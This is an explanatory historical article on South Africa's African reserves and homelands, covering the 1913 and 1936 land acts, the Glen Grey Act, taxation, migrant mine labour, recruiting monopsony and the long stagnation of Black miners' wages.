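# Labour reserves and homelands in southern Africa: how a self-governing traditional sector was kept powerless

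## What the reserves and homelands were

The homelands were ten areas, covering about an eighth of South Africa, that the country's white government treated from the 1950s until 1994 as the separate national territories of its Black majority. They grew out of older reserves, land that colonial governments and later the Union of South Africa set aside by law for African occupation. Families there farmed small plots under chiefs, but much of the money they lived on came from work in gold mines, white-owned farms, factories and kitchens, often hundreds of kilometres away. Four homelands took independence between 1976 and 1981, but only South Africa and the four themselves recognised it. All ten ceased to exist in April 1994, when South Africa held its first election open to every adult.

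"Reserve" is the usual term for these areas before the 1950s. A "homeland" was a reserve or group of reserves for which the government set up a separate, ethnically defined administration after 1951. Critics called the homelands "Bantustans". Writers often call the household farming, kinship support and chiefly rule of these areas the "traditional sector", and the white-controlled mines, commercial farms, factories and towns the "modern sector". The word "traditional" is only a convention, because government policy reshaped the farming, families and chieftaincies.

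### Land left after conquest

White settlers and African kingdoms fought over most of what is now South Africa for about a century from 1779. The settlers won, but the African farming peoples in the eastern half of the country did not collapse in number. Beinart and Dubow (1995), in *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa*, contrast this with the Americas and Australasia, where disease and settlement reduced the earlier inhabitants to small minorities. In 1910 whites were still only a little over a fifth of South Africa's population.

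The reserves began as remnants of defeated states. The historian Colin Bundy argues in *Casting a long shadow* that the land Africans kept mattered as much as the land they lost. In the Cape and Natal, both British colonies, the old Zulu, Xhosa, Mthembu and Mpondo kingdoms shrank but stayed largely in place. The Boer republics, which Dutch-speaking settlers had founded in the interior, pushed Sotho, Venda, Tswana, Pedi and Tsonga communities into smaller pockets.

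Diamond mining, from the 1860s, and then gold mining gave the reserves a new importance as a source of large numbers of cheap workers. The mines hired through recruiting organisations that the Chamber of Mines, the owners' association, ran for its members. Economists call a labour market with one buyer, or with buyers acting as one, a monopsony; such a buyer can hold wages down. Under the migrant labour system, men worked on fixed contracts and then went home, while their families stayed in the reserves. Influx control, the laws and permits that governed which Africans could live or look for work in a town, kept most families there.

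Many Africans lived outside the reserves. The 1911 census counted about 4 million Africans in a population of just under 6 million, and an official commission under Sir William Beaumont then worked out where they lived. According to the Helen Suzman Foundation's *The Natives' Land Act* (2013), the commission found that 48.6 per cent lived on reserves, mission land and African-owned farms, which together made up 8.9 per cent of the country. Another 36.5 per cent lived on white-owned farms, and 12.2 per cent in towns. These shares varied widely by province. Three-quarters of Africans in the Cape lived on reserve or African-owned land, compared with one in fifteen in the Orange Free State, where nearly four-fifths lived on white farms as tenants, sharecroppers or labourers.

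### Seven per cent, then thirteen

Parliament turned this patchwork into national law with the Natives Land Act of 1913, three years after the four colonies joined to form the Union. The Act listed "scheduled native areas" covering about 7 per cent of the country. Its text, reproduced in Politicsweb's *1913 Natives Land Act*, barred Africans from buying or renting land from non-Africans outside these areas, and barred non-Africans from buying or renting any land inside them. The Governor-General could approve exceptions to either rule. Offenders faced a fine of up to £100, or up to six months in prison if they did not pay.

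Whites already owned most of South Africa by 1913, so Bundy calls it "just wrong" to say, as popular accounts often do, that Africans lost their land that year. Beinart and Delius (2014), in *The Historical Context and Legacy of the Natives Land Act of 1913*, describe the Act as a "holding operation", a statement of intent whose early effects were limited and fell mainly on Black tenants of white farmers. It also had large gaps. In the Cape, where the vote depended partly on property, the restrictions did not apply if they would have stopped a man from qualifying to vote. Africans also used the Act's exception clause to buy land. Harvey Feinberg and André Horn, in a study quoted by the Helen Suzman Foundation, counted more than 3,200 farms and lots that Africans bought between 1913 and 1936.

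The ban on white buyers won the reserves some unexpected defenders. The liberal historian W. M. Macmillan told a conference in 1923 that open competition in land had twice ruined the Griqua, a people of mixed Khoikhoi and European descent, and that free entry for whites would soon leave other Africans landless too. The statute confined African ownership to a small part of the country, but it did protect that part from richer bidders.

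The Native Trust and Land Act of 1936 raised the ceiling on reserve land to a little over 13 per cent of South Africa. In the same year Parliament took Cape Africans off the common voters' roll. The 13 per cent figure is often wrongly attributed to the 1913 act, an error that the historians William Beinart and Peter Delius correct in the Mail & Guardian's *1913 land act* (2013). A state trust had to buy the extra land from white owners, and by 1939 it had acquired only 1.5 million morgen, or roughly 1.3 million hectares. More than forty years later the CIA's *South Africa's Black Homelands* (1983), a handbook based largely on South African official data, reported that the total still fell short of the 1936 goal.

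The sources disagree about how much of South Africa's farmland lay in the 13 per cent of its area set aside for the reserves. Bundy equates the reserves with about half of the land that had enough rain for crops, since most of them lay in the wetter east. The CIA counted about 15 per cent of homeland territory as arable, much the same proportion as in the rest of the country, which would give the homelands about an eighth of South Africa's arable land. The two are probably measuring different things, since land can have enough rain for crops and still be too steep to cultivate. Nine-tenths of Transkei, the largest homeland, is hill or mountain.

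### From reserves to ten governments

In 1948 the National Party, the party of Afrikaner nationalism, narrowly won an election in which almost all eligible voters were white, and began to build apartheid. Until then the reserves had been places where Africans could hold land. The new government gradually made them, in stages, the basis of separate political units.

The Bantu Authorities Act of 1951 replaced elected-style councils in the reserves with tribal authorities, each consisting of a chief and councillors, and placed regional and territorial authorities above them. In 1959 a law recognised eight African "national units", later ten, which the government defined mainly by language. A constitution gave Transkei an assembly and a cabinet in 1963 and made it the first self-governing territory, meaning a homeland with its own legislature that was still legally part of South Africa. A 1971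 law allowed the other homelands to become self-governing too. An Act of 1970 had already made Black South Africans citizens of homelands, including people who had spent their whole lives in Johannesburg.

The last stage was independence, which Transkei took in October 1976, Bophuthatswana in December 1977, Venda in September 1979 and Ciskei in December 1981. These four are usually called the TBVC states, after their initials. The other six homelands had refused independence or had not yet reached it when the government stopped offering it in 1990. The interim constitution of 1994 returned all ten to a single South Africa.

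The table uses the CIA's figures for area and 1980 population. "Assigned" means everyone the government counted as belonging to the homeland, wherever they lived.

| Homeland | Main group | Location | Area (sq km) | Residents | Assigned | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transkei | Xhosa | Coast between East London and Natal | 41,620 | 2,622,000 | 4,298,000 | 1976 |
| Bophuthatswana | Tswana | Scattered blocks from the Botswana border to near Pretoria, and one in the Orange Free State | 38,000 | 1,329,000 | 2,435,000 | 1977 |
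| Venda | Venda | Far north, near Zimbabwe | 6,500 | 453,000 | 521,000 | 1979 |
| Ciskei | Xhosa | Beside East London | 5,530 | 630,000 | 1,354,000 | 1981 |
| KwaZulu | Zulu | Scattered through Natal | 31,000 | 3,178,000 | 5,421,000 | No |
| Lebowa | Northern Sotho | Northern Transvaal, near Pietersburg | 22,476 | 1,658,000 | 2,501,000 | No |
| Gazankulu | Tsonga and Shangaan | Northern Transvaal, beside the Kruger National Park | 6,750 | 477,000 | 889,000 | No |
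| KaNgwane | Swazi | Along the Swaziland border | 3,720 | 160,000 | 716,000 | No |
| KwaNdebele | Southern Ndebele | About 75 km from Pretoria | 750 | 166,000 | 380,000 | No |
| QwaQwa | Southern Sotho | Orange Free State, on the Lesotho border | 482 | 155,000 | 1,793,000 | No |

These numbers may be unreliable. The CIA rated South African population surveys as "somewhat less reliable" than the spending figures, and KwaNdebele's officials claimed 500,000 residents where Pretoria counted 166,000. The broad picture still holds, though. Nearly half of the roughly 20 million people whom the government assigned to a homeland lived outside it, and for QwaQwa the share was more than nine in ten.

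On a map, the homelands formed a broken horseshoe from the south-eastern coast up through Natal, past Swaziland and Mozambique, across the north and down the Botswana border. Johannesburg, Pretoria and much of the gold and maize country lay inside the curve. Few homelands were single blocks. KwaZulu consisted of 19 large and about 45 small pieces, with white farms and towns between them.

A homeland's location relative to the cities determined whether its workers commuted or migrated. More than half the inhabitants of Mdantsane, a Ciskei town larger than neighbouring East London, crossed the boundary every day to work in that city. Transkei had few jobs within reach, so its workers left for months at a time. The CIA estimated that, across the ten homelands, about 20 per cent of wage earners worked inside a homeland, 30 per cent commuted and 50 per cent were migrants. According to Bundy, the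 share of Africans living in the reserves rose from 39 per cent in 1960 to 53 per cent in 1980. Lochmann (2022), in *Diagnosing Drivers of Spatial Exclusion*, cites an estimate that some 43 per cent of South Africa's whole population still lived in the former homelands after 1994.

South Africa's neighbours had related arrangements. Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) had reserves under a settler government. South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa ruled, had reserves and later homelands. South African governments wanted to incorporate Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland, but these stayed under British rule until the 1960s, then gained internationally recognised independence as Lesotho, Botswana and Swaziland (now Eswatini). Men from all three still worked in South Africa's mines.

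### Parliaments without much to decide

The homelands had assemblies, cabinets, flags and capitals, and the TBVC states also had presidents and small armies. Bophuthatswana's constitution contained a bill of rights when South Africa's did not.

Yet a homeland cabinet had almost no say over who could take a job in Johannesburg, what a mine paid, where the homeland's boundary ran, or whether a resident remained a South African citizen. Pretoria supplied about two-thirds of the money and lent the white officials who held key posts. It could also abolish a homeland's government. In June 1982 South Africa announced that it would hand KaNgwane to Swaziland, and within days it abolished the territory's assembly and cabinet, which had rejected the idea the year before. KaNgwane's leaders sued. The CIA thought Pretoria expected to lose, and in November Pretoria settled and reinstated them, so the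 courts offered some protection.

Several homeland rulers had considerable power over their own residents. In Venda, Patrick Mphephu lost two elections but stayed in office with the votes of appointed chiefs, having detained some of the newly elected opposition members after the second. These governments could jail a critic or control a chief's pay, but they could do very little about the conditions that made most of their workers leave for jobs elsewhere.

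### One economy or two

From about 1970, South African scholars disagreed bitterly about why the territories were so poor and how their poverty was related to the wealth around them. Maylam (2022), in *The Life and Work of a South African Economist*, follows the dispute through the career of Desmond Hobart Houghton, a liberal economist at Rhodes University in the Eastern Cape. Hobart Houghton and many other liberals saw a dual economy, in which a capitalist sector prospered through white enterprise, skill and investment, while a Black rural sector farmed for subsistence and stayed poor because its methods were inefficient. They thought the solution was economic growth, which would spread modern farming and draw people into better jobs, provided that apartheid did not get in the way.

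Radical scholars, many of them Marxists, replied that there was a single economy and that its rich part had made the other part poor by taking its land and able-bodied workers. The best-known version of this view is a 1972 essay by the sociologist Harold Wolpe, which Beinart and Dubow reprint. Wolpe argued that an employer could pay a migrant less than it cost to support a family because relatives in the reserve grew some of the food and looked after the children, the sick and the old. The reserve subsidy is the part of a family's upkeep that came from reserve farming and kin instead of wages or the state. If Wolpe was right, employers gained from reserves that produced some of what families needed, but not so much that families could live well without sending anyone to the mines.

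The two camps agreed on more of the facts than their language suggests. Hobart Houghton never thought the sectors were isolated from each other. In 1938 he dismissed racial economic segregation as "a Utopian dream" and accepted that the mines' profits depended on low Black wages. The camps disagree about causes: whether African farmers were already failing before they lost land and labour, what happened to harvests once the men had gone, and whether governments neglected the reserves or worked to keep them in a particular condition.

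The single-economy reading does not require a master plan, and Wolpe allowed that the Land Act's usefulness to employers was "possibly unintended". But this reading can make Africans look like mere objects of policy, whereas later historians found chiefs who sent young men out to earn money for guns and rural households that worked hard to make sure migrants came back. After apartheid, politicians revived the dual model as a contrast between a "first" and a "second" economy. Bolt (2014), in *Transcending the economic*, notes that the remedies that follow from this model are to bring the second economy into the first or to lower wages so that people can cross over.

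The answer also affects how we explain why self-governing homelands had so little power. If the homelands were a backward region next to an advanced one, their governments were weak for the same reasons poor governments generally are, and money and time might have helped. But if they were the poorer part of one economy, a homeland government with real control over land, wages or movement would have threatened the employers and officials who relied on the arrangement, and more money alone would not have given it that control.

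## How land limits and taxes pushed people into wage work

In *The Response of African Peasants in the Cape to Economic Changes, 1870-1910*, Bundy collected dozens of reports of African farmers selling what they produced, mostly from magistrates and official commissions. In 1865 about thirty African landowners in Peddie, a district near the Cape's eastern frontier, held farms of 500 to 1,000 acres each and sold maize, millet and fodder. They were Mfengu, a people who had settled there thirty years earlier. In Fingoland, across the Kei River, some 6,000 families owned 182,000 sheep and in 1870 sold wool worth £60,000, or about £10 a family. Farmers in Herschel sold 30,000 bags of corn, 6,000 bags of wheat and 1,000 bales of wool in 1873. These reports are hard to reconcile with Hobart Houghton's view that custom and old-fashioned methods had kept the reserves poor.

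Most of these sellers farmed communal land and sold their surplus. A much smaller group set out to farm commercially, buying and fencing land and hiring labourers. One of them, S. Sonjica, said he served in the war of 1877, sent part of his pay home as custom required and "cunningly opened a private bank account" for the rest. He bought oxen and a plough with £80 and went on to accumulate £1,000.

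Between 1875 and 1925, African farmers around the town of Alice went from selling more food than they bought to depending on bought food. In 1875 they sold produce worth £19,273 and spent £21,073 in the town's shops, about a fifth of it on food. By 1925 they sold only £10,376 worth of produce. They spent almost as much in the shops as before, but 63 per cent of it now went on food. Because these figures are in money, not quantities of grain, they don't show exactly how much less people grew.

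Southern Rhodesia followed a similar course a generation later. Arrighi (1970), in *Labour Supplies in Historical Perspective*, found that before 1904 African farmers supplied most of the food the mines needed, while white farming was insignificant. One estimate put African sales of grain, livestock and other produce at £350,000 in 1903. Another estimate from that year suggested that earning cash from wages took about three times as much effort as earning it from selling produce, so it made sense for men to stay on their farms.

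Some Africans had already been taking jobs for decades. Keegan's *Primitive Accumulation and Class Formation in the Making of Agrarian Capitalism* dates migration to white farms to the 1820s or earlier, by men who wanted livestock, guns and other goods. These men could go home once they had earned the goods, but their grandsons often could not, because the family's own land no longer produced enough food.

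### The lowest wage worth leaving home for

The economist W. Arthur Lewis built the best-known model of how people move from farming into wage work. His economy has a subsistence sector, where custom gives everyone a claim to a living, and a capitalist sector, which hires for profit. The size of the customary living depends in the end on average output per person. Lewis assumed that family farms had more hands than they needed, so that some people could leave without reducing the harvest by more than they used to eat. They would go once a job paid 30 to 50 per cent more than the living they gave up. In symbols:

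w = (1 + m) × s

Here w is the wage, s is subsistence income, and m lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Employers can hire as many people as they like at this wage, which is what Lewis meant by "unlimited" supplies of labour. They reinvest their profits and hire more people at the same wage until the surplus workers run out. Wages rise sooner if s rises, for example because farmers adopt better methods or get higher prices for their food.

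Economists call the lowest pay for which a person will take a job the reservation wage. Lewis was interested in what might push it up, but the formula works in the other direction too. Suppose a man's share of the family farm is worth £10 a year. An employer then has to offer him £13 to £15. If a new law cuts that share to £5, then £6 10s to £7 10s will do, and nobody has had to order him to work. (The sums are invented.)

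William Barber applied the model to Southern Rhodesia. He estimated that half the able-bodied men could be away for a full year without reducing the harvest, because women did most of the routine field work. Wages should therefore have stayed flat until employers wanted more than half the men, which he thought happened in the late 1940s.

Arrighi replied that this account reversed the order of events. Employers were acutely short of workers in 1896–1903, 1905–11 and 1916–19, long before Barber's surplus was supposed to have run out. There had never been a large pool of idle men, because Shona men worked in the fields at planting and harvest. Real wages rose during the first shortage. But a speculative boom in Rhodesian mining shares collapsed in 1903, and the surviving companies cut costs, partly by organising themselves as a single buyer of African labour. By 1922 real wages were lower than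 in 1904, after fifteen years in which labour had mostly been scarce.

Employers had settled on a customary wage that covered one man's subsistence while he worked and a little for his family's most urgent cash needs. If that wage did not attract enough workers, they looked to the government to supply more. Arrighi argued that political measures did much to widen the gap between what people could produce in peasant farming and in the capitalist sector. Labour became "unlimited" in Lewis's sense only after this, and remained so for about two decades. Clarke (1976) thought that even this account conceded too much to Lewis, because employers were getting labour for less than it cost to sustain, and market forces alone do not bring that about.

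### Less land and worse prices

Bundy ranks the loss of land above every other cause of the Cape farmers' decline. After the frontier war of 1877–78 the colony confiscated the land of the Ngqika Xhosa in the Ciskei, and from then on officials there reported overcrowding, debt, land disputes and young men with no fields. Plots shrank even for the government's allies. Mfengu families in the Ciskei had received 40 to 80 acres each in the 1850s and 1860s. In 1882 a commission gave 700 "loyal" Africans in Thembuland plots of 2 to 32 acres. The standard plot under the Glen Grey Act of 1894 was about 8½ acres.

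Farmers who kept their land found it harder to sell what they grew. Basutoland had been the main supplier of wheat to the diamond fields until American wheat brought by rail from Cape Town undercut it. Branch lines mostly missed the reserves, and ox-wagons could not compete with trains. W. E. Stanford, a magistrate in the Transkei, contrasted the "easy access to the labour market" with the difficulty of moving crops out. A farmer who could not reach a town had to deal with the local trader, who often had no competitor. In Maclear in 1903, grain cost 55 shillings a bag until wagon drivers brought in supplies from elsewhere, which halved the price.

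White farmers faced many of the same droughts and price slumps, but the state helped them. Williams, in *Capitalism and Agriculture*, lists the Land Bank's loans, branch railways, low freight rates for crops and, later, state support for prices. Taxes and export earnings from mining helped to pay for this. African landowners had neither the extra land nor the state support they needed to keep up. European farm implements were also imported duty-free, while the hoes Africans used carried a duty of 25 per cent.

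Bundy compares African peasants in the Ciskei with German peasants who settled there. Both groups drew much the same praise in the 1860s and 1870s. By the twentieth century the Germans were struggling too, although they had larger plots than most Africans, better access to markets and help from the state. Discrimination made small farming in the region much harder, but small farmers there might have struggled even without it.

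### What the taxes did

Colonial governments charged Africans a hut tax, which fell roughly on each household, or a poll tax on each man. Both had to be paid in cash, which many households raised by selling wool or grain. When the Cape annexed Pondoland in 1894 and began to tax it, people in several districts sold surplus crops, while others left for jobs in Johannesburg. Families that earned £10 a year from wool could pay a tax of ten shillings without anyone leaving home. The same tax was much harder to pay when the crop failed or when traders would not pay cash for grain, as happened in each depression.

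The Glen Grey Act combined a tax with a limit on land. Glen Grey was a crowded district near Queenstown. The Act's author, Cecil Rhodes, was both prime minister of the Cape and joint managing director of a gold-mining company. Thompson (1991), in *Cecil Rhodes, the Glen Grey Act, and the Labour Question*, sets out its terms. Surveyors were to divide the arable land into plots of four morgen, about 3.4 hectares, each with one holder. The holder could not mortgage the plot and needed the government's consent to sell it. His eldest son inherited it, but an heir who already had a plot had to choose between the two, so a successful farmer could not build up a bigger farm. The law did allow larger plots for men who already held more land, and officials used this exception to reward loyalty. The plot did not count towards the property qualification for the vote.

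Younger sons inherited nothing. Victor Sampson, a Cape politician who claimed credit for the inheritance rule, hoped it would "force the brothers of the heir to go out" and find a living elsewhere. The Act also put a labour tax of ten shillings a year on every man the magistrate thought fit for work, unless he had spent three months of that year working outside the district. In *The Glen Grey Speech*, Rhodes called the tax a "gentle stimulus" and told parliament that nine-tenths of Africans would have to spend their lives in manual labour. A man who did not pay and had no goods to seize could be imprisoned with hard labour for up to twelve months on a second conviction.

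In that speech, Rhodes also quoted a wage of 2s 6d to 3s a day for African farm workers in the western Cape. There were twelve pence (d) in a shilling (s) and twenty shillings in a pound. Comparing this wage with the charges in the Act gives a rough idea of how much work the law could make people in Glen Grey do in 1894.

| Charge | Amount | Days of farm work at 2s 6d | Days at 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
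| Labour tax, yearly | 10s | 4 | 3⅓ |
| District rate, yearly minimum | 5s | 2 | 1⅔ |
| Rent to the state on four morgen, yearly | 15s | 6 | 5 |
| First survey payment and stamp duty, once | 55s | 22 | 18⅓ |
| Remaining survey cost, yearly for four years | 12s 6d | 5 | 4⅙ |

At the lower wage, a man without a plot could pay the labour tax and the rate with one six-day week of work. A new plot-holder who was exempt from the labour tax owed at least 75 shillings at the start, or about five weeks' work, and then roughly two weeks' work a year until he had paid off the survey. The table leaves out the existing hut tax of ten shillings, which the new rent may have replaced. Rhodes was complaining that labour was too expensive, so the wage he quoted may be too high. At half that wage, all these periods would double.

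Men stayed away for most of the year because their fields no longer fed their households, which then had to earn money all year round. Taxes could start people off in wage work, and they made it risky to have no cash, but they do not explain such long absences.

The labour tax hardly operated, and the government later dropped it. One member of the Cape parliament remembered it as almost a dead letter. According to figures given in the debate of 1894, 5,000 of Glen Grey's 7,000 men were already out at work before the Act began. Ally (1985), in *The Development of the System of Individual Tenure for Africans*, found that officials largely imposed individual plots against strong opposition and eventually abandoned the policy. Glen Grey tenure would have created a growing class of landless people, whereas the communal tenure that prevailed in the reserves instead gave migrant workers a place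 to leave their families.

Taxes could also keep workers away. Southern Rhodesia charged a poll tax of 20 shillings. An Irish MP complained that it was keeping out workers from Nyasaland and Portuguese territory because it applied even to men with years of unbroken service (Hansard, 1908).

### The double effect of the 1913 Act

Some African farmers had escaped the crowded reserves by buying land. In Komgha, in the eastern Cape, Africans bought 20,000 acres between 1902 and 1907, largely from struggling white farmers. Many of the buyers came from Fingoland, where they had no room to expand. The Natives Land Act of 1913 was meant to stop such purchases but only partly succeeded.

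The Act also restricted African farmers who did not own land. Sharecroppers worked white-owned farms with their own oxen and ploughs and gave the owner part of the harvest, usually about half. Under the text of the Act on Politicsweb, this was hiring land, so the ban on renting outside the reserves covered it too. A genuine "farm labourer" could stay if he gave at least ninety days' service a year and paid rent only in labour. Existing tenancies could continue until parliament decided otherwise, except in the Orange Free State, where sharecroppers lost that protection at once.

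The Act pushed fewer Africans into wage work than a farming journal quoted by Rich (1976) had hoped when it welcomed the prospect of Africans "simply being allowed to work in return for a wage". Some landowners used the Act to evict tenants or turn them into servants. But poorer white farmers needed the sharecroppers' harvests and did not want them to go, and the state often did not intervene. South African History Online's *Intervention from Above* describes independent African farming on white-owned land in the Transvaal that lasted well into the 1930s.

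The Act's ban on white buyers in the reserves, which Macmillan had defended, also suited employers of migrants. If whites had bought up the reserves, workers' families would have had to move to the towns and farms, and someone would have had to house and feed them there. About ten years earlier, Richard Rose-Innes, a Cape lawyer, had proposed to an official commission that each man be given a plot too small to live on, but where "he could leave his wife and children" while he was away at work. Wolpe later argued that keeping families in the reserves allowed employers to pay a migrant less than his family needed.

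Rhodes had already faced the same choice in Glen Grey. Many of his parliamentary allies in the Afrikaner Bond, a party of white farmers, wanted Africans to have plots they could sell, so that whites could buy them. Rhodes wanted to keep such districts as "reservoirs of labour", so he required government consent for every sale. This protected the reserves from white farmers but, as Williams points out, not from the state, which could still dispose of the land as it chose.

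### Who wanted the workers?

From the 1970s many radical historians treated these laws as a way to supply labour to the gold mines. The sociologist Eddie Webster counted the Glen Grey Act among three central laws that produced the mines' workforce. Thompson is unconvinced. By 1894 Rhodes depended on the Afrikaner Bond's votes to stay in office, and its members complained constantly about the shortage of farm workers. Rhodes told parliament that Africans from the east could take railway jobs, forcing the Coloured workers who had left farms for those jobs to return. Thompson also looked for a link to neighbouring coal mines, in which Rhodes had just bought shares for the diamond company De Beers, but found no evidence of one. The mines do not seem to have hired many Glen Grey men.

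The 1913 Act also strongly reflected white farmers' interests. In the Mail & Guardian, Beinart and Delius argue that it aimed to keep Africans on white farms, as workers instead of tenants, at a time when mines and towns were offering higher wages. Mine-owners, by contrast, wanted well-populated reserves from which they could recruit men. Williams describes the policy as an unstable compromise between the two groups.

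Sol Plaatje's *Native Life in South Africa* also describes a political panic about land. An official return appeared to show Africans buying 50,000 morgen a year, and it "scared every white man in the country". Much of that land had belonged to Africans since the 1860s and 1870s. White friends and missionaries had held it for them because the old Transvaal republic did not let Africans register land in their own names. The owners were now transferring the titles into their own names, but this correction came too late. *The Natives Land Act, 1913*, a chapter on the politics of the Act, concludes that most theories about the Act's purpose lack substantial evidence, and treats its passage largely as a concession to a group of MPs the government needed to appease.

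It is hard to argue from this evidence that mining companies were the main force behind either law, though they gained from both the shortage of land and the protected reserves. Labour was also not the only aim, since many white politicians wanted separate territories for their own sake. Beinart and Delius see the 1913 Act as a foundation for that longer project.

### How many farmers prospered?

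Bundy's evidence comes disproportionately from successful districts and from officials keen to report progress. He described the fully commercial farmers as a small proportion and never claimed that most Africans were prosperous. He also lists drought, cattle disease, the division of land among kin and the departure of ambitious young people for schools and better-paid work among the causes.

Beinart and Delius doubt that the 1913 Act destroyed a class of surplus-producing farmers, because the African elite of the period mostly sought its future in education and the professions. They think the sharecroppers, who were free of chiefs and communal land rules, had a better chance of competing with white farmers, and that the Act did undermine them over the long run. They add that households in most of the reserves already relied partly on migrants' wages by 1913.

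In *The Settler Economies*, Mosley argues that historians relied too much on what native commissioners said. He compiled statistical series for Southern Rhodesia and Kenya instead, and used them to question whether African farming declined and whether real wages stagnated, but he admits that his data are often bad too. Williams likewise notes that farm output grew in at least some South African reserves in the first half of the twentieth century, though not always as fast as the population.

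That last qualification matters a great deal because Lewis's formula depends on output per person. A reserve's total grain harvest could grow every decade while each family still had less to fall back on when a recruiter offered a wage.

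## How recruiters and pass laws controlled workers

In 1969 a man in Malawi who wanted a job in a South African gold mine first had to show that he had paid his taxes. *The Long Run Effects of Labor Migration on Human Capital Formation* (Dinkelman and Mariotti, 2015) describes the steps. His chief and then the tax office confirmed that he owed nothing. At a recruiting station, staff checked that he weighed enough and gave him papers to take to the district officer, who arranged his travel documents. He then returned to the station to wait for transport south. At the mine, a test in which he sorted coloured shapes determined whether he would do mechanical work, and he was assigned to very heavy, heavy or light work after a physical examination.

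A recruit's contract usually lasted two years. Until the mid-1970s he could not legally resign, because South African law treated leaving early as the crime of desertion. He lived in a compound, a hostel that the company ran for its African workers. Some compounds that the economist Francis Wilson visited in the 1960s had dormitories for up to 90 men, according to his Daily Maverick obituary, *A heart on fire, with a mind on ice*. Companies could control when the men went out. *We Must Speak for Ourselves* (Breckenridge 1996) describes a night in 1940 when about 600 workers at the Marievale compound demanded that the gates be opened so they could march forty miles to Johannesburg with their complaints.

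A migrant mineworker's wife and children stayed at home. Until 1969 the law let gold mines provide family housing for no more than 3 per cent of their Black workers, and foreigners did not qualify. South Africans made up at most a third of the workforce, so Wilson, in *Quotes from 'Migrant Labour in South Africa'*, put the share who could get a family house at 1 per cent.

The mine held back two-thirds of a Malawian miner's wages until he returned home. A man who came back in 1969 after two years collected about 276 kwacha, or 138 for each year of work. The best-paid common job in Malawi, labouring on a tea or tobacco estate, paid about 94 kwacha a year, less than even the withheld part of a mine wage. After a compulsory stay in Malawi, the miner could sign up again.

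Recruitment in the Transkei depended more on credit. Traders and private recruiters advanced a man cash or cattle, and he worked off the debt at the mine. *'Not Wholly Justified'* (Glover and Money, 2021) reports that in Pondoland, a district of the Transkei, the total lent in advances of more than £26 grew from £142 in mid-1904 to £17,264 a year later. Deferred pay, which began in the Transkei in 1918, was voluntary for South Africans. It suited mine-owners, who lost fewer men to desertion, and rural traders, who could expect customers to return with money.

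### How the mines became one buyer

From 1902 the Bank of England bought the mines' gold at a fixed price, so the companies could not pass on higher costs. They had little influence over what they paid for machinery and power, but they could keep African wages down if they stopped bidding against each other for workers.

The Chamber of Mines failed three times to organise a single buyer of labour before succeeding after 1912 with two recruiting bodies. The Native Recruiting Corporation (NRC) hired in South Africa and in Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland, the three neighbouring British territories. The Witwatersrand Native Labour Association, usually called Wenela, hired in Mozambique and the countries further north. The government helped by limiting advances to £2, which removed the private recruiters' main attraction. It also cut the number of recruiting licences in the Transkei by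 three-quarters between 1912 and 1918. The NRC then lent traders the money for the smaller advances.

The Chamber also capped the average wage its members could pay African workers, a limit that *Mines and Migrants in South Africa* (Lucas, 1985) calls the "maximum permissible average". A mine could pay a fast driller more, but then had to pay other men less to stay under the cap. It could not draw workers away from other mines by paying everyone better.

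A simple monopsony model shows what an employer gains from this. Suppose the wage needed to attract L workers is w = 20 + L, and the last worker hired adds 110 − L to the value of output. Competing employers hire until the value added by the last worker equals his wage. This happens when 20 + L = 110 − L, with 45 workers at a wage of 65.

A single buyer of labour must raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker. Its wage bill is L × (20 + L), so an extra worker costs it about 20 + 2L. It stops hiring when 20 + 2L = 110 − L, with 30 workers at a wage of 50. The last of them adds 80 to output. Hiring one more would raise the wage to 51, adding 81 to the wage bill but only about 79 to output.

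This employer will complain of a labour shortage even though it chose the wage that causes it. At a wage of 50 it wants 60 workers but gets only 30. It can get more without raising pay by recruiting elsewhere. If a second territory opens up where people are just as willing to work, twice as many workers are available at any given wage, so w = 20 + L/2, and an extra worker costs 20 + L. The employer, still the only buyer of labour, now hires 45 people at 42.5. It has 50 per cent more workers and pays each of them 15 per cent less.

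| Recruiting areas | Employers | Workers hired | Wage | Value of last worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Competing | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| One | Single buyer | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Two | Competing | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Two | Single buyer | 45 | 42.5 | 65 |

As other South African employers offered better pay, fewer local men came to the mines, which hired abroad instead of matching the offers. South Africans were a minority of the mines' African workforce from the early 1940s and only a fifth of it by 1974. Planters in Nyasaland and Southern Rhodesia, who also wanted cheap workers, persuaded the colonial authorities to limit how many men Wenela, the mines' recruiting agency, could hire in Nyasaland. In 1967 the government of independent Malawi, formerly Nyasaland, lifted the quotas, and the number of Malawians in the mines tripled within seven years.

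The model fits only if higher pay would have brought in more workers. The industry had long argued that it would not, because Africans were "target workers" who went home once they had earned a certain sum. Lucas tested this claim with data from 1948 to 1973 and found that a 10 per cent wage increase brought in 1.4 per cent more workers within a year. His equation implies an eventual increase of roughly 9 per cent as old contracts ran out, although 26 annual observations are too few for a very precise long-run estimate. In the example above, a 10 per cent rise from a wage of 50 would attract about 17 per cent more workers. The less workers respond to pay, the more a single buyer of labour gains by holding it down, so the Chamber's position was probably stronger than the buyer's in the example.

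Lucas also found that the gold mines' hiring before 1974 was consistent with a single buyer of labour using its power. I would not rely heavily on this finding, because so much changed in 1974 that a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret.

The Chamber's written wage ceiling is more direct evidence, as is its decision to raise pay in the 1970s to attract more workers.

The economic historian Charles Feinstein calculated that doubling African miners' pay before then would have cut dividends and taxes by almost two-thirds. Nattrass and Seekings (2010), in *The Economy and Poverty in the Twentieth Century in South Africa*, use this result to argue that the industry depended on cheap labour. But the calculation takes white miners' pay as given, and between the wars they earned about ten times as much as Africans. The colour bar, which reserved skilled jobs for whites, prevented the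 companies from saving money on white wages.

### Sixty years without a raise

In the 1960s Wilson used the Chamber of Mines' annual reports to calculate what African miners had earned since 1911. At 1938 prices, their average pay was R72 a year in 1911 and R71 in 1966. The *Financial Mail* put the figures on its cover, and the Chamber did not dispute them. In *Labour in the South African Gold Mines 1911–1969* (first published in 1972), Wilson (2011) blames the low pay on collusion between the mining groups and argues that white miners took all the gains from rising productivity. By 1970 white gold miners earned more than 20 times as much as Black gold miners.

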